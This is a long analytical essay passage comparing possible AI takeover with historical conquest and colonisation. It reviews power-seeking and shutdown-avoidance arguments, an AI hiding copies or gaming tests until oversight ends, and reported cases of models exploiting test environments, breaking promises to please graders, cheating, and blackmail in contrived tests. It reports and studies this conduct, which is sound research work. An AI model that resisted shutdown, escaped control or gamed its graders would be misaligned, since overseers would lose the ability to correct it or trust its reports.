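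Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money in ordinary ways, such as earning a monthly salary. Far fewer people pursue it at great expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, partly because most people don't find the prospect appealing.

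Only catastrophic goal pursuit would amount to conquest. The theorems mostly support the first claim and, for idealised agents, some of the second. Thorstad points out that power in Turner's sense is also useful to an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales. He adds that shutdown avoidance, the best-supported result, is different from trying to take over. An agent might hide from the people who want to switch it off and otherwise leave them alone.

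The bank example works because we already know what sort of person Thorstad is. The Spaniards who melted down Atahualpa's ransom came from a country whose law and religion forbade theft, but whatever scruples they had did little to protect the Incas. People with ordinary human motives have repeatedly engaged in catastrophic goal pursuit against particular groups of outsiders, though not against all of humanity. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on an AI caring about humans in general, and caring enough to limit how it pursues its goals.

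One agent can also have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but are so meek that they would accept whatever topping anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody is disempowered. He thinks an agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of others when they want different things and will not give way. An AI that mostly wanted what people want would have much less reason to take control from them.

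Even where there is a conflict, an agent has to decide whether a bid for power is worth the risk. Tarsney leaves such calculations for future research, but a simple one is possible. Suppose there are 100 outcomes, with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the agent does nothing, it gets one particular outcome. If it bids for power, it has a chance q of choosing freely among the other 99, but gets 0 if the bid fails. The probability that a random agent prefers to bid is 0.99 × q. Just under half of such agents would therefore try if they had an even chance of success, and about a tenth would if they had a 10 per cent chance.

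These figures depend heavily on the spread of values. If only one of the 100 outcomes is worth anything to the agent, 99 agents in 100 have nothing to lose and would make the bid however small its chance of success. If all but one of the outcomes are equally good, 99 in 100 already have a good outcome and would take no risk. In both cases the values are impartial between outcomes, and neither case requires assuming a desire to dominate.

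Many of Cortés's men resembled the first kind of agent, having sold everything they owned to join him. The Ming emperor was nearer to the second, if Dreyer is right that tribute and acknowledgement satisfied him. An agent therefore goes from finding power useful to conquering others for it when its present prospects leave its goal largely unsatisfied, it has a good enough chance of success, and it cares too little about the people in the way. The theorems do not show that AI will meet all three conditions.

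### Whether trained goals are like random ones

A random draw represents what someone should expect if they know nothing about an agent's goals, but developers have some knowledge of those goals because they train their systems for particular purposes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some of the swapped versions are more likely to arise than others. They add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

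Thorstad illustrates the point with the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it would be strange to conclude that he was lucky not to be one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list doesn't change this. Three quarters of the ways of rearranging his values would then favour some crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. He thinks an AI able to learn values from reasonably good training data would be in a similar position.

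This seems to me the strongest objection to applying the theorems to actual systems, and Turner has moved towards the same view. He now thinks his first paper was badly mistaken to treat reward as what an agent tries to maximise. Training a system with a reward need not make that reward the system's goal. He has written that he lost thousands of hours to work on power-seeking theorems because of this mistake. In a 2024 memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he went further and described his field as partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas". He still thinks the theorems are relevant to systems that plan according to their own internal goals.

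In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to replace random goals with learned ones by considering all the goals compatible with what a system did in training. *The Veto Variable* summarises their result as showing that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their approach is closer to how people make AI, because it excludes goals that training would have corrected, but it doesn't establish which of the remaining goals training tends to produce.

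Thorstad discusses some small experiments that illustrate how training goes wrong. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where there were many, and in a new environment it cut them down so fast that it destroyed the forest. Each agent had learned something close to what its trainers wanted, so its goal doesn't look like a random draw. The difference between the learned goal and the intended one became important only when the agent's surroundings changed.

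A goal close to the intended one is better than a random goal if it includes some concern for people. But both of these agents had learned to want more and more of something, and extra resources are useful for that kind of goal. Errors in training could therefore be more or less likely than a random choice of goal to give an AI a reason to seek power.

Thorstad notes that a near miss need not be dangerous. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He describes two kinds of misalignment that could lead to catastrophe. The AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that harm. He finds no example of a training failure that comes close to either, and observes that many of the known examples involve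 very simple systems.

Thorstad's evidence about more capable systems is thinner. Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligent AI that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan but, like Pinker's reply about badly worded orders, leaves open whether an AI would care. A system that wanted power would also have good reason to give the same answer.

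## Settler colonies and data centres: whether AI would want what humans need

The Spaniards in Mexico and Peru lived off native labour, but colonists elsewhere wanted land and had little use for the people on it. Critics of the conquest comparison say that AI would want neither the labour nor the land.

### Land without its people

The historian Patrick Wolfe did most to establish this distinction. His *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) describes a "logic of elimination", by which settlers break up native societies and build a new one on the land they have seized. He thinks this logic has sometimes led to genocide but distinguishes the two, since settlers can also eliminate a society by removing or absorbing its members.

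Britain founded its first permanent settlement in Tasmania in 1803, partly because it feared the French would claim the island. The National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line* puts the Aboriginal population before colonisation at up to 15,000, while the University of Tasmania's *Telling Places in Country* gives 4,000 as a conservative estimate. By about 1818 fewer than 2,000 Aboriginal people were left. The number of colonists grew from fewer than 3,000 to about 23,500 by 1830. The colonists moved nearly a million sheep onto the best hunting grounds, and the sheep ruined the food and water supplies of the people who lived there.

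War followed in the 1820s. In October 1830 the governor sent more than 2,200 men in lines across the settled districts to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people. The operation, known as the Black Line, cost about half the colony's revenue for the year, and its men are known to have captured two people and killed two. But the survivors began to avoid the settled districts, and most eventually surrendered. The colonists moved about 200 of them to Flinders Island, where most died within a few years. By the museum's count 40 were alive in 1847, or 47 by the university's. Other Aboriginal families survived, mainly on the Bass Strait islands, and 23,580 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2016 census.

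The colonists could do without Aboriginal workers on their farms because Britain was sending them convicts. But sealers and whalers abducted Aboriginal women and children from the coast to work on their ships. Some of Wolfe's critics argue that his two kinds of colony are not so separate, because settlers have often both exploited and displaced native people, and have moved from one to the other.

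Still, the two aims gave colonists different reasons to act. Someone who lived off native labour had a reason to keep people alive and to stop them from leaving. A sheep farmer did not need to rule anybody and might have been content if the Aboriginal people had gone away, but they lived on an island and the grassland was theirs. Being useful also gave people little protection. The Spaniards wanted workers in central Mexico, but most of the native population died in the century after the conquest, mainly in epidemics.

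### What AI gets from people

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023), an essay by four AI researchers in the magazine *Noema*, argues that AI is in neither position. The essay is about extinction, not conquest in general. It rejects the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction, and many of the animals that died out must have been more intelligent than plants.

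They write that when one species causes another's extinction, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or consuming too much, or by altering the environment. They find that current AI does none of these. It doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. It can't hunt anyone, though it could kill large numbers of people if governments gave it control of suitable weapons. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres humans decide to build.

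Richards and colleagues conclude that a superintelligent AI would try to preserve humanity because it would need us to exist, as we need oxygen-producing plants. They think mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, is much more likely than competition.

The Devonian example is good evidence that intelligence alone does not decide which species survive. But it also shows that a species can cause extinctions without wanting anything from its victims. The plants had no motives, and they did the damage by changing surroundings that other species depended on.

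The comparison with oxygen is less reassuring than Richards and colleagues intend. People depend on plants, yet they have cleared a large part of the world's forests to grow the few kinds they prefer. An AI that needed chip engineers would have a reason to keep them alive, along with the people who feed and train them. But that need would not give it a reason to keep everyone alive, or to let the engineers decide whether to switch it off. If people stayed alive because an AI needed their work, and had no say in how it used them, their world would be like a labour colony.

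One published reply to the essay makes a similar point. It accepts that AI depends on people for now, but argues that governments have economic and military reasons to give AI more and more authority over infrastructure, so people could lose control of the future while AI still needed them. The reply doesn't predict when AI could do without people, and allows that it might take 15 years or 150.

Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into building power plants for it. They recommend teaching the public to recognise manipulation and developing software to combat it, as people already do against phishing emails. These measures are sensible, but an AI with money might not need to deceive anyone. Construction companies build power plants for paying customers, and most of their workers never meet the customer.

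### How much of the work machines can do

Richards and colleagues make one important exception. They write that a superintelligent AI might decide humans were superfluous or a drain on resources, and kill them, if machines did all the mining, shipping and cable-laying, built and maintained the power plants, chip factories and data centres, and ran the supply chains that connect them. In 2023 they thought such an economy was unlikely for the foreseeable future, because robotics was advancing much more slowly than AI. They also thought people could intervene at each major step towards it.

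Chip-making is among the most automated industries, yet it still needs people. Samsung has set up a team to develop robots for its chip plants. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that the first target is likely to be preventive maintenance, which "still depends heavily on engineers". In November 2026 Samsung was reportedly working with its rivals SK Hynix and Micron on a common standard for charging mobile robots. *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reports that they hope this will help lead to plants with no workers. Samsung aims to reach that goal by 2030, but the companies are still some way from it, as they are still working out how to charge the robots.

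Factories as a whole are further behind. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. That is 152 for every 10,000 employees. Most of these robots do fixed, repetitive jobs. Power stations can run with small crews, but people still build and repair them and supply their fuel.

Humanoid robots could in principle take over jobs designed for human bodies. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year before. About 70 per cent went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. The rest did real work, usually a single task in a controlled area. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, for example, humanoids spent 11 months loading sheet-metal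 parts. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to use humanoids in full production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. The International Federation of Robotics does not expect mass adoption of all-purpose factory humanoids in the near or medium term.

Richards and colleagues are still right that AI depends on people, but their checkpoints are more doubtful. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, connects Samsung's plan for unmanned fabs to an expensive dispute with its workers over bonuses. If that is right, Samsung has an ordinary commercial reason to take a step that Richards and colleagues regard as a warning sign. Each such step may save money, while the danger they describe arises only when nearly all the steps are complete, so it would be hard to persuade a company to stop at any particular one.

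### Sites, electricity and water

An AI would need somewhere to put its computers, electricity to run them and usually water to cool them, but not pasture or a homeland. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres, including those that run ordinary websites and business software, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, mostly for cooling.

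Newer data centres are very large. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a planned Meta site of up to 1.4 gigawatts in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people. Stargate Frontier, at 1.82 gigawatts, and Nexus Hubbard, at 6.4 gigawatts, are under construction in Texas. Nexus Hubbard is meant mostly for the AI company Anthropic. If it ran at full power all year, it would use about 56 terawatt-hours, more than an eighth of what the world's data centres used in 2024. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the site would draw as much power as 64 million human bodies.

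People who live near such sites have begun to resist them. On 3 November 2026, American voters in 10 states sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Piqua's residents voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's plan. In an NBC News exit poll, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills, water and air pollution. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door.

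These disputes are between people and companies. Meta chose Piqua, and no AI system asked for the site, so the votes aren't evidence about what AI wants. They do count against the claim that AI doesn't compete with humans for resources, at least if the claim is about computers rather than motives. The machines already use things that people nearby want for themselves, and an AI acting for itself would need the same things unless it found another way to run.

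The outcome also differs from Tasmania's. The people who already lived in Piqua could vote, and the company has to obey the law. This gives some support to the idea of checkpoints, but the voters were mainly worried about their bills and surroundings, and a company they turn away can try another town. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres have about 45 per cent of planned American capacity, leaving more than half in other states.

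### Doing without a body

Conquerors had bodies that needed food and could die. An AI's trained network is a set of numbers that anyone with access to the file can copy. If a fire destroys the computers running one copy, a backup can still run elsewhere. Bostrom therefore thought that an AI might care little about any one copy.

The earlier example of a robot with a 100-day task shows how much difference this could make. The probability that somebody would switch the robot off before it finished was about 0.63, and disabling the switch would lower its expected score by 0.05. If a backup had more than about a 92 per cent chance of taking over and finishing the job, the robot would do better to leave its switch alone, because the chance of the task going unfinished would be less than 0.05.

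But a backup is only useful if someone runs it, and people who switch a system off because they object to what it is doing are unlikely to start an identical one. In that case, the chance of a backup finishing the job is close to zero, and the AI again has a reason to avoid being switched off. It could solve this problem by keeping copies on computers that its owners didn't control. So it might have less reason than an animal to defend one body and more reason to spread.

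Copying an AI is also much faster than raising a human. A child takes many years to become useful to an army or a colony, and the colonists of Tasmania needed 27 years to increase roughly eightfold, even with new arrivals. Richards and colleagues note that digital copying is nearly instantaneous. A new copy doesn't have to grow up, but it does need a computer to run on. If each copy used one kilowatt, a purely illustrative figure, a site the size of Nexus Hubbard could run 6.4 million of them. Running more would depend on how quickly anyone could build more sites.

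An AI without a body could still have large material needs. A person can eat only so much, and any extra food is useless except for sale or display. An AI with a large enough task could put every additional computer to work, though one that only had to answer a few letters a day would have no use for a million copies of itself.

An AI without a body would also share fewer needs with humans. The settlers in Tasmania destroyed other people's food, but they needed breathable air and fresh water too. Computers don't need to breathe, and although excess heat harms them, an AI could tolerate some environmental changes that would kill people. The third route to extinction that Richards and colleagues describe, through changes to the environment, might therefore be easier for an AI than for any human conqueror.

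### Going to space instead

Some people who expect AI to be harmless reply that the solar system is enormous, so an AI that could live anywhere in it would not need to fight over one crowded planet. It could leave for the asteroids, which have plenty of metal and sunlight and no inhabitants.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, answers that a superintelligent AI would not spare Earth just because it could easily do so. He imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson shell. If it left a gap so that sunlight could still reach Earth, it would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same proportion of his wealth was $77.18. Being that rich did not mean that he would give a stranger $77.18.

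The figures are correct. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with an area of πR², where R is its radius. At Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth therefore intercepts a share of R²/(4d²). With a radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance of 150 billion metres, this comes to 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the same share of $170 billion is about $77.

Humans might hope to pay for their sunlight. Yudkowsky replies with the law of comparative advantage, which shows why two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia would need 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

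Both countries gain from trading compared with leaving each other alone, but the calculation leaves out the option of taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans in the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people who lived there, but that those people's labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. The same was true in Tasmania. An AI could probably produce more of what it wanted with Earth's share of sunlight than humans could offer in exchange for it.

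He acknowledges that his argument assumes an AI that would want all the sunlight rather than stop at a few gigawatts. One of his reasons for assuming this is that training an AI to solve hard problems also trains it to be persistent. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into a computer system that had failed to start. The model found a way into the software that was running the test and restarted the system with a command that revealed the answer. The model was persistent, but its task had a definite end and it was still trying to do what the test had set it, so the example falls well short of showing that an AI would want all the sunlight.

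If an AI wants as much energy as possible, going to space makes the Sun more attractive. The blog post *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that the theoretical limit on how much a computer can calculate rises with its energy, most of which is in its mass. But the AI would still begin on Earth. Until it had built enough elsewhere, the power plants and factories here would be nearly all it had, so the tiny fraction that Yudkowsky calculates would not describe the choice it faced. If its first rockets and mines had to come from human industry, its conflict with people could be over before it reached the asteroids.

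### What slight concern would buy

Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that doesn't care about people. He allows that it might leave the gap if it had "some fondness" for something on Earth that needed sunlight. A commenter on the forum version of the post, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, agrees that superintelligences with no concern for people would not leave them any sunlight. But an AI might have a little concern for people, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even a very small amount might be enough, because people would need only a very small part of the resources a superintelligence could have.

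On Yudkowsky's figures, an AI that wanted the Sun's energy for something else would still leave the gap if it valued life on Earth at more than about one part in two billion of everything it could do with that energy. Arnault would not give $77 to every stranger, but most rich people have given that much to something they cared about only slightly.

Sparing people would also carry a risk for an AI beyond the lost sunlight, because people left alive and free might build a rival AI or attack its machines. If it put the chance that they would ruin its plans at one in a million, sparing them would lower its expected success by about 2,200 times as much as leaving the gap for sunlight. A concern for humans of one part in a million would still be enough to spare them, but an AI with less would have a reason to kill people or take away their ability to interfere. Taking away that ability might satisfy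 a mild fondness for humans, but it would still disempower them.

An AI that cared slightly about humans might also act on that concern in ways people would hate. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, need 800 gigawatts. This is less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although the figure leaves out the energy wasted in farming. An AI that wanted only to keep the species going could do so with much less than a whole planet, and it could keep far fewer than eight billion people. Christiano's argument therefore makes survival more plausible than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests, but it doesn't show that people would keep the lives they have now.

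### When nobody's labour is necessary

Dependence on labour has often led to exploitation. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (2026), the historian Dagomar Degroot suggests that people's use of increasingly capable machines has disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism. This reverses the usual comparison by casting humans as the colonists and AI as the labour.

An AI with good robots would have no such reason to exploit people. It would not need to force anyone down a mine or keep anyone working in the chip plants. Critics of the conquest comparison are right that what the Spaniards mainly wanted in Peru would be worth very little to it. But people whose work is necessary can also bargain. Samsung's workers could press for bonuses because the company could not make chips without them, and they would lose that bargaining power if the plants could run without workers.

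Yudkowsky illustrates this with horses. Farmers and carters worked them hard, but fed and stabled them, until tractors and cars could do the same jobs for less. The United States had more than 20 million horses around 1915, and about 3 million horses and mules by 1960. The number fell without a war against horses, as owners stopped breeding and feeding animals that cost more to keep than they earned, and sent many of them to slaughter.

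Horses survived largely because people enjoy riding and racing them. Their numbers suit their owners, who also decide where they live and whether they breed. Unlike horses, humans can see the change coming and can still refuse to hand over the mines, power plants and factories. If they did hand them over, an AI that no longer needed human work would have less reason to control people for its own profit, but whether it left them enough to live on would depend mostly on whether it cared about them or still had something to fear from them.

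## Dog breeding and market competition: which traits AI development selects

LeCun and Zador argue that AI has no drive to dominate because it did not evolve. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will act on AI too. Competing companies and armies copy whichever AI systems work best, and he expects many rounds of this copying to produce selfish systems. If he is right, AI could acquire, without anyone intending it, something close to the evolved drives that critics of the conquest comparison say it lacks.

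Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, takes his conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes. AI agents can differ in their goals and in how well they plan. Developers build new versions from old ones or train them to imitate old ones, and customers replace inaccurate agents with better ones. Hendrycks adds that many generations of software could pass within minutes, so selection could change AI much faster than it changes animals.

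Hendrycks then has to show that selection would favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would die out. In his AI example, most companies tell their agents not to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agents not to get caught. The second kind of agent has all the options of the first, plus some illegal ones. Sometimes an undetected crime will be profitable, and other companies will copy the successful agents or lose business to them. He expects deception and self-preservation to spread in much the same way, and doubts that a few careful developers could prevent this, because less careful ones would outcompete them.

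Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks illustrates them with the history of web browsers, in which Chrome spread and Internet Explorer died out, though neither browser had motives. His argument therefore depends on the step from selection to selfishness, and he uses "selfish" very broadly. He writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems, because this reduces human control. By that standard, the tractors that replaced American horses were selfish too. People could lose control of their future to systems that were selfish only in this sense, but those systems would not have a conqueror's motives.

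### Who does the choosing

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He places each population in a "Darwinian space" with a separate scale for each feature of an evolutionary process, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own characteristics rather than luck. Most wild animals are clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Empires are a marginal case, because they grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce.

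Boudry and Friederich think AI is a marginal case too. AI companies borrow ideas from rivals, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers sometimes replace a whole design instead of making small random changes. The borrowing is not very reassuring, though, because if companies copy each other's successes, a harmful trait that came with a success could spread quickly. Antibiotic resistance often spreads in a similar way, because bacteria can pass genes to others that are not their offspring.

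Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to another scale, which runs from blind selection to selection by intelligent agents with foresight. Lewontin's conditions apply regardless of who or what decides which variants survive, so dog breeding satisfies them as well as life in the wild does. But the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from the wild. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks them, or at least stop it from breeding. Hendrycks had set the distinction aside in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree with him about biology, but think the distinction is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

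They use "domestication" to mean only that humans control reproduction. They acknowledge that people have bred some dogs to fight, and that an army could breed AI to kill. A domesticated AI is therefore not necessarily safe, and its traits depend on what its breeders want.

### Forty years of foxes

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known experiment on domestication in Siberia in 1959, with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described it in *American Scientist* in 1999. Experimenters offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. They did not train the foxes, and they let only the friendliest breed, usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. They classed foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as "elite". By the tenth generation 18 per cent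 of pups were elite, and by the twentieth 35 per cent. In 1999 the figure was 70 to 80 per cent.

The same institute later bred another line of foxes for aggression towards people, and that also worked. The two lines support Boudry and Friederich's view that the result depends on the breeder.

Popular accounts add that the tame foxes developed floppy ears, curly tails and spotted coats, although nobody had selected for them. In 2020 the biologist Kathryn Lord and her colleagues challenged this claim. They traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century, and found that some of these features were older than the experiment. The foxes were therefore not wild when the experiment began, so ten generations underestimates how long it takes to tame a wild species. The criticism does not undermine Trut's report that the foxes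 became friendlier.

An advanced AI might know what its developers were looking for and behave accordingly, whereas a fox pup does not know that its reaction to a human hand will determine whether it breeds. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI with this knowledge would try to subvert its own domestication, but they object that the argument is circular, because an AI would have no reason to pretend unless it were already selfish.

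This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, who tries to explain where the selfishness would come from. It doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich explicitly exclude from their paper. If people scrapped every coffee robot that tampered with its off switch during testing, a robot that knew this would have a reason to leave the switch alone until the tests were over. Wanting to deliver coffee in future would give it that reason, even if it weren't selfish.

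### What customers would choose

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether competition between companies could produce selfish AI that no single company wanted. They answer with examples from other industries. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, and the resulting lawsuits helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

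They concede that AI may be harder to regulate because it has so many more uses, and because engineers don't understand its inner workings as they understand a reactor's. But they point out that breeders also worked for centuries without understanding inheritance. The breeders' experiments sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, but their selection still wasn't blind.

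The airline example works partly because the customers are on the plane, so those who care about their own lives will avoid a dangerous airline. A company that buys an AI agent may not suffer from the harm the agent does to others, and it would profit from an agent that broke the law without getting caught. Such a company would know what it was choosing and still spread the trait that Hendrycks fears, because foresight protects people only if those who choose have some reason to care about everyone affected.

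Regulation and liability can provide that reason, and both were important in making nuclear power and flying safer. Hendrycks also recommends regulation, so his disagreement with Boudry and Friederich is partly about how well it would work. He believes competition will weaken safety measures, while they expect testing and regulation to put many different pressures on AI, few of which would favour selfishness.

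### Selection among a model's own answers

Boudry and Friederich mostly discuss selection between whole AI systems, but reinforcement learning also selects among the answers of a single model. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader, usually a program, scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

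Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. For a trait that is visible in the answers themselves, the equation is:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and T is the average of s over all the model's answers. ω is the probability of an answer after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if the answers that become more likely tend to show the trait more strongly.

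Suppose a model flatters the user in 10 per cent of its answers, and one training step makes those answers 1.5 times as likely. Flattery rises to 15 per cent, and the covariance is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. This can happen even if the grader didn't reward flattery, as long as the flattering answers were more often correct. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and quote Darwin's warning that a breeder who selects for one trait will almost certainly change others unintentionally.

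The first test of the idea was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on an answer's quality and not on a second trait. That trait spread when it tended to occur in good answers and declined when it tended to occur in bad ones. If no answer had the trait, it could not spread.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from another person, and the hints were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. They rewarded the model only for correct answers. They measured how far wrong hints swayed the model, and their estimates from the Price equation closely matched the changes over 100 training steps. The equation is true by definition, so this mainly confirmed that researchers can estimate it from a sample of answers. The equation could help developers notice an unwanted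 trait spreading, but they would have to know which trait to measure.

Traits can also pass from one model to the next, because developers often train a new model on example answers that an older "teacher" model wrote. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that was prone to confusion about the date and, in a highly contrived test, to blackmail. Both habits came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, removing the examples did not eliminate the habits, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. Hendrycks's retention condition therefore holds in a strong form, and developers can't always remove a trait by discarding the examples that seem to carry it.

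### Learning to please the grader

Turner now warns that training a system with a reward does not necessarily make reward its goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the extent to which it does in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that it forms beliefs about its grader and does what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves like an obedient one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

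The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capability-only training run with no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on different invented documents. In one test, one copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

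| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke promises about as often before reading the documents as after, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Believing that the grader wanted honesty did change its behaviour. It then kept its word, but apparently because it thought this would earn the reward.

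Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the versions' preference changed comparatively little during training. This second comparison rules out the possibility that later versions simply paid more attention to the documents.

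Højmark and colleagues also examined gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, but by 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on its tests.

The effect does not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for a training course, applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to reveal the cause, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce a reward-seeker.

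*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several models and training methods. They hope such measurements will let researchers test arguments about why traits spread. Most of these arguments have so far been qualitative.

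Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to seek reward, because working out what the grader rewards is a general strategy that scores well on many kinds of task. If they are right, reward-seeking should depend on the variety of training tasks as well as the amount of training.

Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. It can practise a trick for each kind 1,000 times. If every attempt is instead a different kind of task, it can practise each trick only once, but it can practise working out what the grader checks 10,000 times. Developers need this variety if they want a model that can do almost anything.

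Like seeking reward, working out what the user wants is a general strategy, and it earns just as much if the grader rewards exactly what the user wants. Seeking reward earns more when the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit. Better graders would therefore reduce the advantage of seeking reward, but they wouldn't stop a model that already sought it, because that model would still score highly.

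### A taste for reward and a taste for rank

A reward-seeking AI and a chimpanzee with a drive for rank got their motives in similar ways. Selection favoured chimpanzees, or AI answers, that did well by some measure, and it produced a motive that usually led to doing well, without anyone having to intend it.

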